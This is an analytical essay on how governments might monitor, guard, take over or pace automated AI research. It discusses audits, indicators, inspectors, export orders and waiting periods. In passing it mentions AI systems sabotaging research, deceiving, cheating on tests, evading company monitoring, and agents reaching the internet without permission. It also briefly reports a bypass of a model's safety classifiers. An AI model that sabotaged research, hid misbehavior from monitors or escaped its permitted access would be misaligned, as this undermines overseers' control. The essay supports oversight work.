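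The White House Accord, which Trump signed on September 29 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, comes closer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and keep it from accessing systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

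The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

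The Accord applies during training as well as deployment, so it can cover a model long before release. An auditor who tests whether research agents stay within their limits will probably learn a lot about how the company uses them. But that knowledge may not reach the government, because the four layers end at the company's own board. The layers also concern safety controls, so nobody has to measure how much of the research AI does or how fast the research is going. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add a measure of research automation without a new law.

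Congress has stricter proposals before it. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and incident reports within 72 hours, much as New York does. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, addresses automated AI research more directly. It would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. The words "when unprompted" look like a loophole, because a company could argue that its agents speed up research only when told to.

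Compulsory federal reporting has a precedent. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it.

### What to measure

A government that could demand figures from AI companies would have to decide which ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some show how much of the research AI does, and others show whether AI progress is speeding up or whether people can still supervise the work.

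| Indicator | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | AI's potential to do research, before companies rely on it | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Costly, and dependent on the choice of tasks |
| Staged sabotage | How often the company's monitoring catches an AI told to subvert research | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted |
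| Misalignment tests | A tendency to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Models increasingly recognize tests |
| Compute efficiency | Faster progress, if the compute needed for a given score drops sharply | Doesn't show the cause |
| Staff surveys | Where AI saves time, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI influence on choices such as starting a training run | Staff may understate it |
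| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Errors that get past human review | Companies may define defects differently |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Misses the attempts that succeed in staying hidden |
| Number and performance of researchers | Replacement of people, and a loss of human supervisors | Staff numbers may rise until automation is nearly complete |
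| Use of compute | A shift toward running AI inside the company | Markets and efficiency gains also affect it |
| Capital share of research spending | A shift in spending from people to compute | Larger training runs have the same effect |
| AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from written rules |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues think four of these are promising for confidential reports to government: AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, the use of compute and the capital share. Companies already closely track their compute and research spending. To report the other two, they would first have to define a major decision and an act of subversion, and build systems to record them.

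The indicators are more useful together. Suppose a company's capital share, the percentage of its research spending that goes to compute, rises from 80% to 90%. AI agents may be replacing staff, or the company may just have paid for a very large training run. A breakdown of compute use would help an official tell the difference, because agents would use more compute for internal inference, while a large run would use more for training. Similarly, a growing role for AI in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in the AI's work were also increasing.

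In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. Some of these would help forecast an explosion. If companies disclosed how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, economists could estimate the returns to research effort much better than they can by counting people who publish papers. Other indicators, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate of efficiency gains, would help detect an explosion as it began. Reports on how a company decides to give AI a larger role in research, how it supervises that AI and what has gone wrong would show whether people were still in control.

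Anthropic and OpenAI already publish several such figures, but neither has proposed a level at which they would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The thresholds in their safety policies describe effects instead. Anthropic's is reached when two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, happen in one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is reached when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Deciding when a company has reached either threshold takes judgment, as METR found with Anthropic's July models.

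A legal trigger could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Kwon and Casper consider this kind of trigger well targeted but hard to verify, because the company would have to report how it uses the system. A limit on total inference compute would be easier to check, but it could catch a harmless system that answers millions of simple questions and miss a small one that does important research.

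### Inspectors inside the company

Governments could also place their own people, or independent auditors, inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues suggest this for companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of ability. They also suggest independent evaluation of models before internal use. Such an evaluation would come early enough, but it would test the system only once, whereas an inspector who stayed at the company could follow the system as it keeps changing.

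They point to two American models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they have real-time access to monitoring data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones. The inspectors and examiners see confidential information without publishing it, and their agencies can act on what they find. The nuclear commission can order a reactor to shut down, and the bank regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

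A resident inspector at an AI company could see how it allocates its chips, read the agents' logs, and compare the agents' written permissions with what they actually do. The inspector could also attend the meeting where managers decide whether agents may start training runs unsupervised. This would largely solve the circular problem, because someone who works in the building knows which systems exist and which records to ask for.

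The comparison has limits. A reactor has a settled design and known safe operating ranges, whereas nobody has agreed on a measurement that would show AI research is going too fast. Inspectors would need to understand the most advanced research, and the companies they inspected could offer them much better pay. Inspectors might also come to share the companies' views. Anyone who learned several companies' methods would be an obvious target for spies.

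A government would not need many inspectors. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. A permanent team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would total 15 people, or perhaps a few dozen with managers and technical support, though hiring them would be harder than funding them.

Fist and colleagues would start with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. They want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff under an earlier Institute for Progress plan, and let it station some of them inside AI companies. They also want CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. Their report responds to a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to prepare ways to pace automated research.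 They intend its 23 recommendations to be worth adopting even if the danger proves small.

On disclosure, they are more cautious than Chan and colleagues. They would legally require companies to report incidents and to publish their risk management plans and the documents that set out how their models should behave. They would also give whistleblowers more protection. But companies could choose whether to publish figures on how far they have automated their research, so the government would depend on their goodwill for the numbers most relevant to self-improvement. CAISI's staff inside the companies could partly make up for this.

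The Institute for Progress also wants intelligence agencies to develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which would work without the chip owners' cooperation. These would be mainly useful abroad, where American inspectors have no right of entry. The report calls for a joint unit of American agencies to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies, their suppliers and their regulators.

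Monitoring compute shows how much automated research a company could be doing, but not how much it is doing. Large data centers are hard to hide, and their electricity use may help distinguish training from inference, though an operator could try to disguise one as the other. But if two companies run the same number of chips on inference, one to answer customers' questions and the other to run a million AI researchers, they could look much alike from outside.

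### Is visibility the right place to start?

The case for gathering information first is that it takes little effort and rules out no later policy. A government needs much the same facts whether it ends up protecting the research, slowing it or leaving it alone. Companies already collect many of the figures for their own accounts, and the figures would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, since automated research also affects jobs and security. Fist and colleagues add that an unprepared government might respond to public pressure with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centers.

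But the information might come too late, because most of the 14 indicators measure automation that has already happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that if a single human task, such as choosing the overall direction, were holding back a company's research, automating it would barely change the indicators but could greatly speed up progress.

Quarterly reports could also be too slow. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software quality would begin about eight months after full automation and take 2.6 months, less than the three months between reports. A resident inspector or a continuous feed of data would avoid that delay, though officials would still need time to decide what to do.

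Information also has limited value to a government that can't act on it. The executive order disclaims any licensing power and the Accord is voluntary. Publicity can still have an effect, as it did when the Hugging Face break-in helped bring about the leaders' Call, but the political process is slow. Kwon and Casper list stronger options, including fines that grow with a company's revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. A government could also bar a company from releasing models until it showed that its internal use complied with the rules. That would threaten its income, although a company that expected an intelligence explosion might accept a few months of lost sales.

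Companies also control most of the figures. They may understate automation because they fear intervention, or overstate it to impress investors. Even honest companies can choose what to count, and METR's experience shows how much companies can withhold from the public. Officials could compare the figures with tax accounts, electricity use and what employees tell them, since it is much harder to distort several sources that have to agree than to distort one number. They can make these comparisons only if they have a legal right to the records.

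Monitoring AI companies is a sensible first step if the government also decides in advance what it will do with the information. For example, a law could give inspectors permanent access and require a company to stop expanding its use of research agents if the agents began to evade the company's monitoring. Without such a decision, officials might see an intelligence explosion begin but spend its first months arguing over what the information meant.

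## How might a state guard the research, or take it over?

A foreign spy would want mostly the same information about automated research as an inspector. If the research is as valuable as its developers think, a government has to worry about who else obtains it, regardless of how fast the government lets it proceed. The government can protect the research while companies continue it, or take it over. The United States tried several kinds of protection in 2026, but a takeover remained a proposal.

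### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the obvious target for theft, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its maker's safeguards and without paying to train it. Methods are harder to guard. They include training recipes, code and the knowledge of which experiments failed, and staff remember much of this and take some of it with them when they change jobs.

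A model's outputs are also valuable to rivals. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model is usually weaker than the original but much cheaper to make. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

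Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), cited an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Cutting off Chinese access to American models would widen the American lead if the official is right, but it would do much less if Chinese companies owe most of their progress to their own work.

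Self-improvement makes the theft of a model more serious. An ordinary stolen model goes out of date within months, but a thief could set a stolen research model to work on its own successor. The thief's supply of chips limits how far this can go. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. A thief with a twentieth as much hardware could still run a million, but OpenAI would probably stay ahead. Theft therefore helps a rival with plenty of chips far more than one with few.

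Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, so a company that fears copying has a reason to keep its best research model to itself. Doing so protects its lead but also hides the model from the public.

Outsiders have judged the companies' security to be poor. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher repeated a joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. These sources are anonymous, but there are public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. Harris and Harris say most of the companies have since improved their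 security, though not enough.

One former OpenAI researcher said that the company's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because the government would punish them only lightly for bad security, while they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. This was a guess, but leaving security to companies is a real problem, because money and staff time spent on security are not spent on the next model, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. Even a willing company may need help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that keeping model weights from determined states may be impossible without government assistance.

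### The June 2026 export order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive computer security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

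On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut the models off for everyone.

The two sides gave very different accounts of why this happened. According to David Sacks, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and called the order a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the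 vulnerabilities it had seen the technique find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

Anthropic later tested a range of models, including its small Haiku 4.5, on the single case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, and every one could do the same. That evidence comes from the company itself, but independent specialists made a similar argument. In an open letter reported by SC Media, more than 100 of them called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, a security executive who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, argued that defenders need the best tools because they have to find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. The bypass looks minor on the published evidence, and Commerce's letter contained no technical details to the contrary.

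The legal basis was also contested. Export control law lets the government require a license before a company sends sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

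Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and a license requirement for every foreigner in the world had no precedent. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had advised that using software over the internet is not an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

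Commerce's best reply may be that giving a rival access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because the rival could extract the model's abilities by questioning it, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the human-readable source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because a rival could use them for distillation.

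No court settled the matter. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. It withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

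In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including early government access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for official research. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government had obtained in 18 days much of what its June 2 executive order had made voluntary.

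The order affected other companies and countries too. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. A measure meant to guard an American lead can therefore encourage other countries to build competing systems.

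Many critics also doubted the government's motives. After a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those actions "slim". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models of similar ability. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with outside assessment and protection against political favoritism,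 both of which the order lacked.

The order would have been an odd way to control self-improving research. Unlike a rule on public release, it applied inside the company, where it stopped foreign researchers from using the models but left American researchers free to use them to build the next generation. If it had lasted, it would have slowed the research mainly by keeping out some researchers, possibly including some needed to fix the safeguards.

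### The request to pause research on codes

By December the government was concerned with a line of research as well as products. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, and to confine any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says that the report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and that the agency had made the request weeks earlier.

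VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account and includes Google among the companies that had reported unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the United States already has something like a licensing system, with secret rules and decisions.

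On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years early.

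The companies did not mention any request to pause. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing the reports. The accounts may be compatible, because a pause on one subject would hardly slow AI as a whole.

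The companies also promised safeguards to keep both their internal and commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on common codes. A company whose AI does the research can restrict a subject by making its models refuse to work on it, which would be much harder with thousands of human researchers. In principle, a company could restrict certain kinds of AI research the same way, though outsiders would find it hard to check that it had.

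### The earlier dispute over cryptography

The NSA had clashed with researchers over cryptography before. In 1976 and 1977, academics at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the first public-key codes, which let two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Until then, few researchers outside the agency had worked in the field. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break arms-export law by presenting such work to foreigners. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for a computer scientist's encryption device and the other for a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

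The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could suggest changes, which authors were free to reject. Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes. In 1987, however, the government put a secrecy order on an identification method that three Israeli researchers had already presented at conferences, and withdrew it after more protests.

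Limits on exporting encryption software lasted longer. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back put three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice that the shirt was a munition and could not be exported (Fortune, 2026). By 2000, the government had dropped most of these limits.

This history supports Goldwasser's argument to some extent. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what became the best-known public-key code. GCHQ kept it secret, but this only delayed its spread, because three researchers at MIT discovered it independently four years later.

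A pause in publishing would be easier to arrange in 2026 than in the 1970s, when the NSA faced professors whose careers depended on publishing. A few companies now do the most advanced work, and they already keep much of it secret. But a pause might also delay rivals for less time. If AI systems make such discoveries in weeks, a rival whose models are some months behind could soon repeat them.

### How well secrecy law fits AI research

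Ordinary classification rules apply only to information that the government owns, pays for or controls. They don't cover a company's own discovery, however dangerous, unless the company made it under a government contract. Officials who want to keep private research secret need more specialized powers.

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention if disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it, and about 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The law is a poor fit for AI research because it depends on patent applications, and AI developers tend to keep their best training methods as trade secrets rather than publish them in a patent.

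The Atomic Energy Act is much stronger. It treats information about nuclear weapons as "restricted data", which is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the law to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

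Congress would have to pass a new law to give AI research the same status, and it would struggle to define what is secret. When the first version of the act became law in 1946, most experts on nuclear weapons had worked for the government, and bomb designs had little other use. But researchers have already published many AI training methods, and engineers use them every day for ordinary products. A workable law might cover the weights of the most capable models and the unpublished methods behind them. Even then, courts might reject limits on what researchers can publish.

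Deemed-export rules fit the weights best, because weights are a specific item that an employee can copy. Rozenshtein warns that applying them to weights would lock out any employee who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, and make it harder to recruit the foreign talent American AI depends on. The rules also have large gaps. They generally don't cover published information, and they wouldn't keep the weights from an American working for a foreign government.

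Deemed-export rules govern which people see a technology, so automating the research changes the problem. If AI agents did nearly all the research, a company could let fewer people know its methods, so fewer could sell them. But the agents could also leak them. OpenAI's agents had already gotten onto the internet without permission, and a research agent would have access to its developer's most valuable secrets.

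### The case for a state project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI research. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking information, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. He expected AI to become so important to military power that by about 2027 or 2028 a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and use an enormous cluster of chips. He presented this mainly as a forecast.

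In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb.

Harris and Harris make the fullest case. They spent a year on their report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data center builders. They argue that if China can steal each advance as it happens, the United States has no lead. American agencies don't spy on American companies, so the Chinese government might know more than the US government about a laboratory's latest work. A company can't be expected to defend itself against a foreign state, especially if it depends on Chinese parts for its data centers and on chips made in Taiwan.

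Harris and Harris want work on secure facilities to begin early, even without a full national project, because a secure data center takes years to build and some of the protection can't be added afterward. If the government waits until AI is plainly a military technology, it may have to run the final stage of the race with equipment that an enemy has already compromised.

A state project could also end the race between American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each hesitate to slow down alone, but a single project could pause for a safety test without falling behind a domestic competitor. It would also give the government much of the information it lacks, because officials would run the laboratory themselves.

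The evidence for urgency is less solid than the argument about security. Harris and Harris report insiders' claims that AI was already writing up to half of their laboratory's code in February 2025. Anthropic's figure for January 2025 was a low single-digit percentage. The insiders may have worked at another laboratory or counted differently, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about unnamed sources.

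The government might be able to control the companies without buying them. Under the Defense Production Act, it can compel a company to accept contracts that are necessary for national defense and can control the supply of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials might use these powers to reserve so much compute for a state project that nobody else could do a large training run. The companies would remain private in name. It is disputed whether this would be lawful without the approval of Congress or the courts. Nationalization would be very expensive because the government would have to compensate the owners. Investors valued Anthropic alone at over $900 billion in mid-2026, about as much as the United States spends on defense in a year.

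### The case against a takeover

Governments seldom take over a whole industry to protect a military technology. Electricity, steel, computing and jet engines are essential to modern armed forces, but private companies supply most of them. The state usually buys general-purpose products and keeps only the final, specifically military steps secret. If AI is like electricity, an army could use commercial models and protect the data and tools it combines with them.

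This comparison is weaker for a model that can do AI research. A foreign power that copied such a model would have what it needed to make better ones, so waiting to guard only the military applications would be too late. But the government could protect the weights without taking over everything else. It could set security standards, pay for guarded data centers and screen people with access, much as it does with companies that build bombers.

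A national project could also alarm rivals. Harris and Harris want one that includes offensive operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. They also treat a Chinese investment program worth roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars as a possible first step toward a national superintelligence strategy. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion from an American national project, which would be stronger evidence of such a strategy than an investment program. Those officials might then speed up their own country's work or try to sabotage the American effort. A company's research can worry them too, but it does not commit the US government to a race.

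A takeover would also give extraordinary power to a very small number of people. Harris and Harris acknowledge that existing checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a nuclear arsenal is useful mainly for deterrence and destruction, while advanced AI could help a leader every day with surveillance, propaganda and administration.

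When Commerce shut off Anthropic's models in June, the company objected publicly, a customer sued and independent experts disputed the technical case. They could do this because the government did not own the company. Inside a secret state project, a similar disagreement might never become public, and staff who spoke about it could go to prison.

Foreign researchers are perhaps the hardest problem. Harris and Harris consider them a security risk, because many researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese citizens and the Chinese government is known to put pressure on people with family or money in China. Excluding them would remove that risk, but the laboratories would lose a large part of their workforce, and some of those excluded would take their knowledge to a rival. Exclusion would do less harm if AI took over most of the research, but a government that waited for that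 would leave the laboratories exposed until then.

A state project makes most sense if the research will soon be decisive, theft can't be stopped otherwise, and rivals would race anyway. There is fairly good evidence that theft is a serious danger, but much less evidence for the other two conditions. Security standards and government help for private laboratories would address the danger of theft whether or not those two conditions hold.

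### Safeguards for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralized US research project could be made less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize the research. She wants the project's leaders to keep asking whether they can control systems smarter than people, and to be ready to give up the race if they can't. She also wants them to plan from the start for what happens after they succeed, including how to use their advantage without violence and without threatening other countries' sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible, and says the project should turn to diplomacy if it is.

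Her seven proposed safeguards begin with reports from technical staff to the project's leaders. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities, and whenever "effective compute" had grown by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. OpenAI's safety policy used a factor of two at the time, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. For the listed abilities, the bar for a report would be lower than the bar for a pause, so that leaders had some warning.

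The growth trigger is particularly useful for self-improving research because a report would be due at each doubling of effective compute. Reports would come more often as the research accelerated, even if the project added no chips, while quarterly reports could fall behind.

Urgent warnings would go through a special channel modeled on CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them in a formal dissent process.

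Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would stop at set checkpoints until its developers had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Internal auditors would check how well the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

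The project would also have a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI, so that the project could stop racing if such an agreement became possible.

The last safeguard is a plan for automated research. The board would set firm limits on the authority of AI systems, and human oversight would increase as those systems sped up the work. The project would also have to plan how to use automated researchers for safety as well as capability. This safeguard deals most directly with an intelligence explosion but is also the hardest to keep to, because more oversight slows research and the project would exist to win a race.

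A president who had created the project to beat China might appoint board members who shared that aim, or try to dismiss those who voted to stop. Congress could give members fixed terms and require the project to tell congressional committees about any board decision that was overruled. To judge those reports, lawmakers would need enough technical staff of their own and access to a program that the executive branch would have strong reasons to keep secret.

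## Can a state slow the research without stopping it?

A government that leaves AI research in private hands can still try to pace it, which means limiting how fast it advances without ending it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that people who dislike strict safety rules could still support pacing. Slower progress would give lawmakers and security specialists time to react, and would make it less likely that a frightened government cracks down on the whole industry.

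The value of pacing depends on what people do with the extra time. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the faults that now worry researchers. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. Each method of pacing can be roughly judged by whether it provides that time and whether developers spend it on alignment.

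The idea already had wide support inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, has 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that AI's abilities could grow too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that pacing would require.

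The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not commit to using it, which may partly explain why so many signed. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing the research would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare. Leicht and the Institute for Progress both expect unprepared politicians to resort to cruder methods, such as shutting down a laboratory.

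### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also set a "speed limit" on self-improvement and hold models back at certain levels of ability.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei notes that companies have used AI in small ways for years, such as making their chips' calculations more efficient, and that the danger lies at the other extreme, where AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period would slow self-improvement without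 requiring anyone to decide exactly when research becomes "automated".

Suppose a company finishes a new research model every 120 days and has to wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. The company can use each model for 45 days before the next one arrives. It then continues with the same model for another 75 days while the successor waits. If new models arrive faster, the picture changes:

| Time between new models | Use before the next arrives, with a 14-day wait | Use before the next arrives, with a 75-day wait |
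|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 106 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 76 days | 15 days |
| 75 days | 61 days | None; research is always one model behind |
| 50 days | 36 days | None; research is one or two models behind |
| 25 days | 11 days | None; research is always three models behind |

A fixed wait restricts research more as the research speeds up. It also limits how often models can build their successors. If every model has to wait 75 days before it can help build another, there can be fewer than five new generations a year, however fast the work goes. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26.

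The delay would still be modest, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only a little worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland belongs to the group that built the computer model, so the two estimates are not independent, and he calls the uncertainty high. But both fall well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

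Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment that it might extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the gap between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors, since the company had gone public earlier that month. Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

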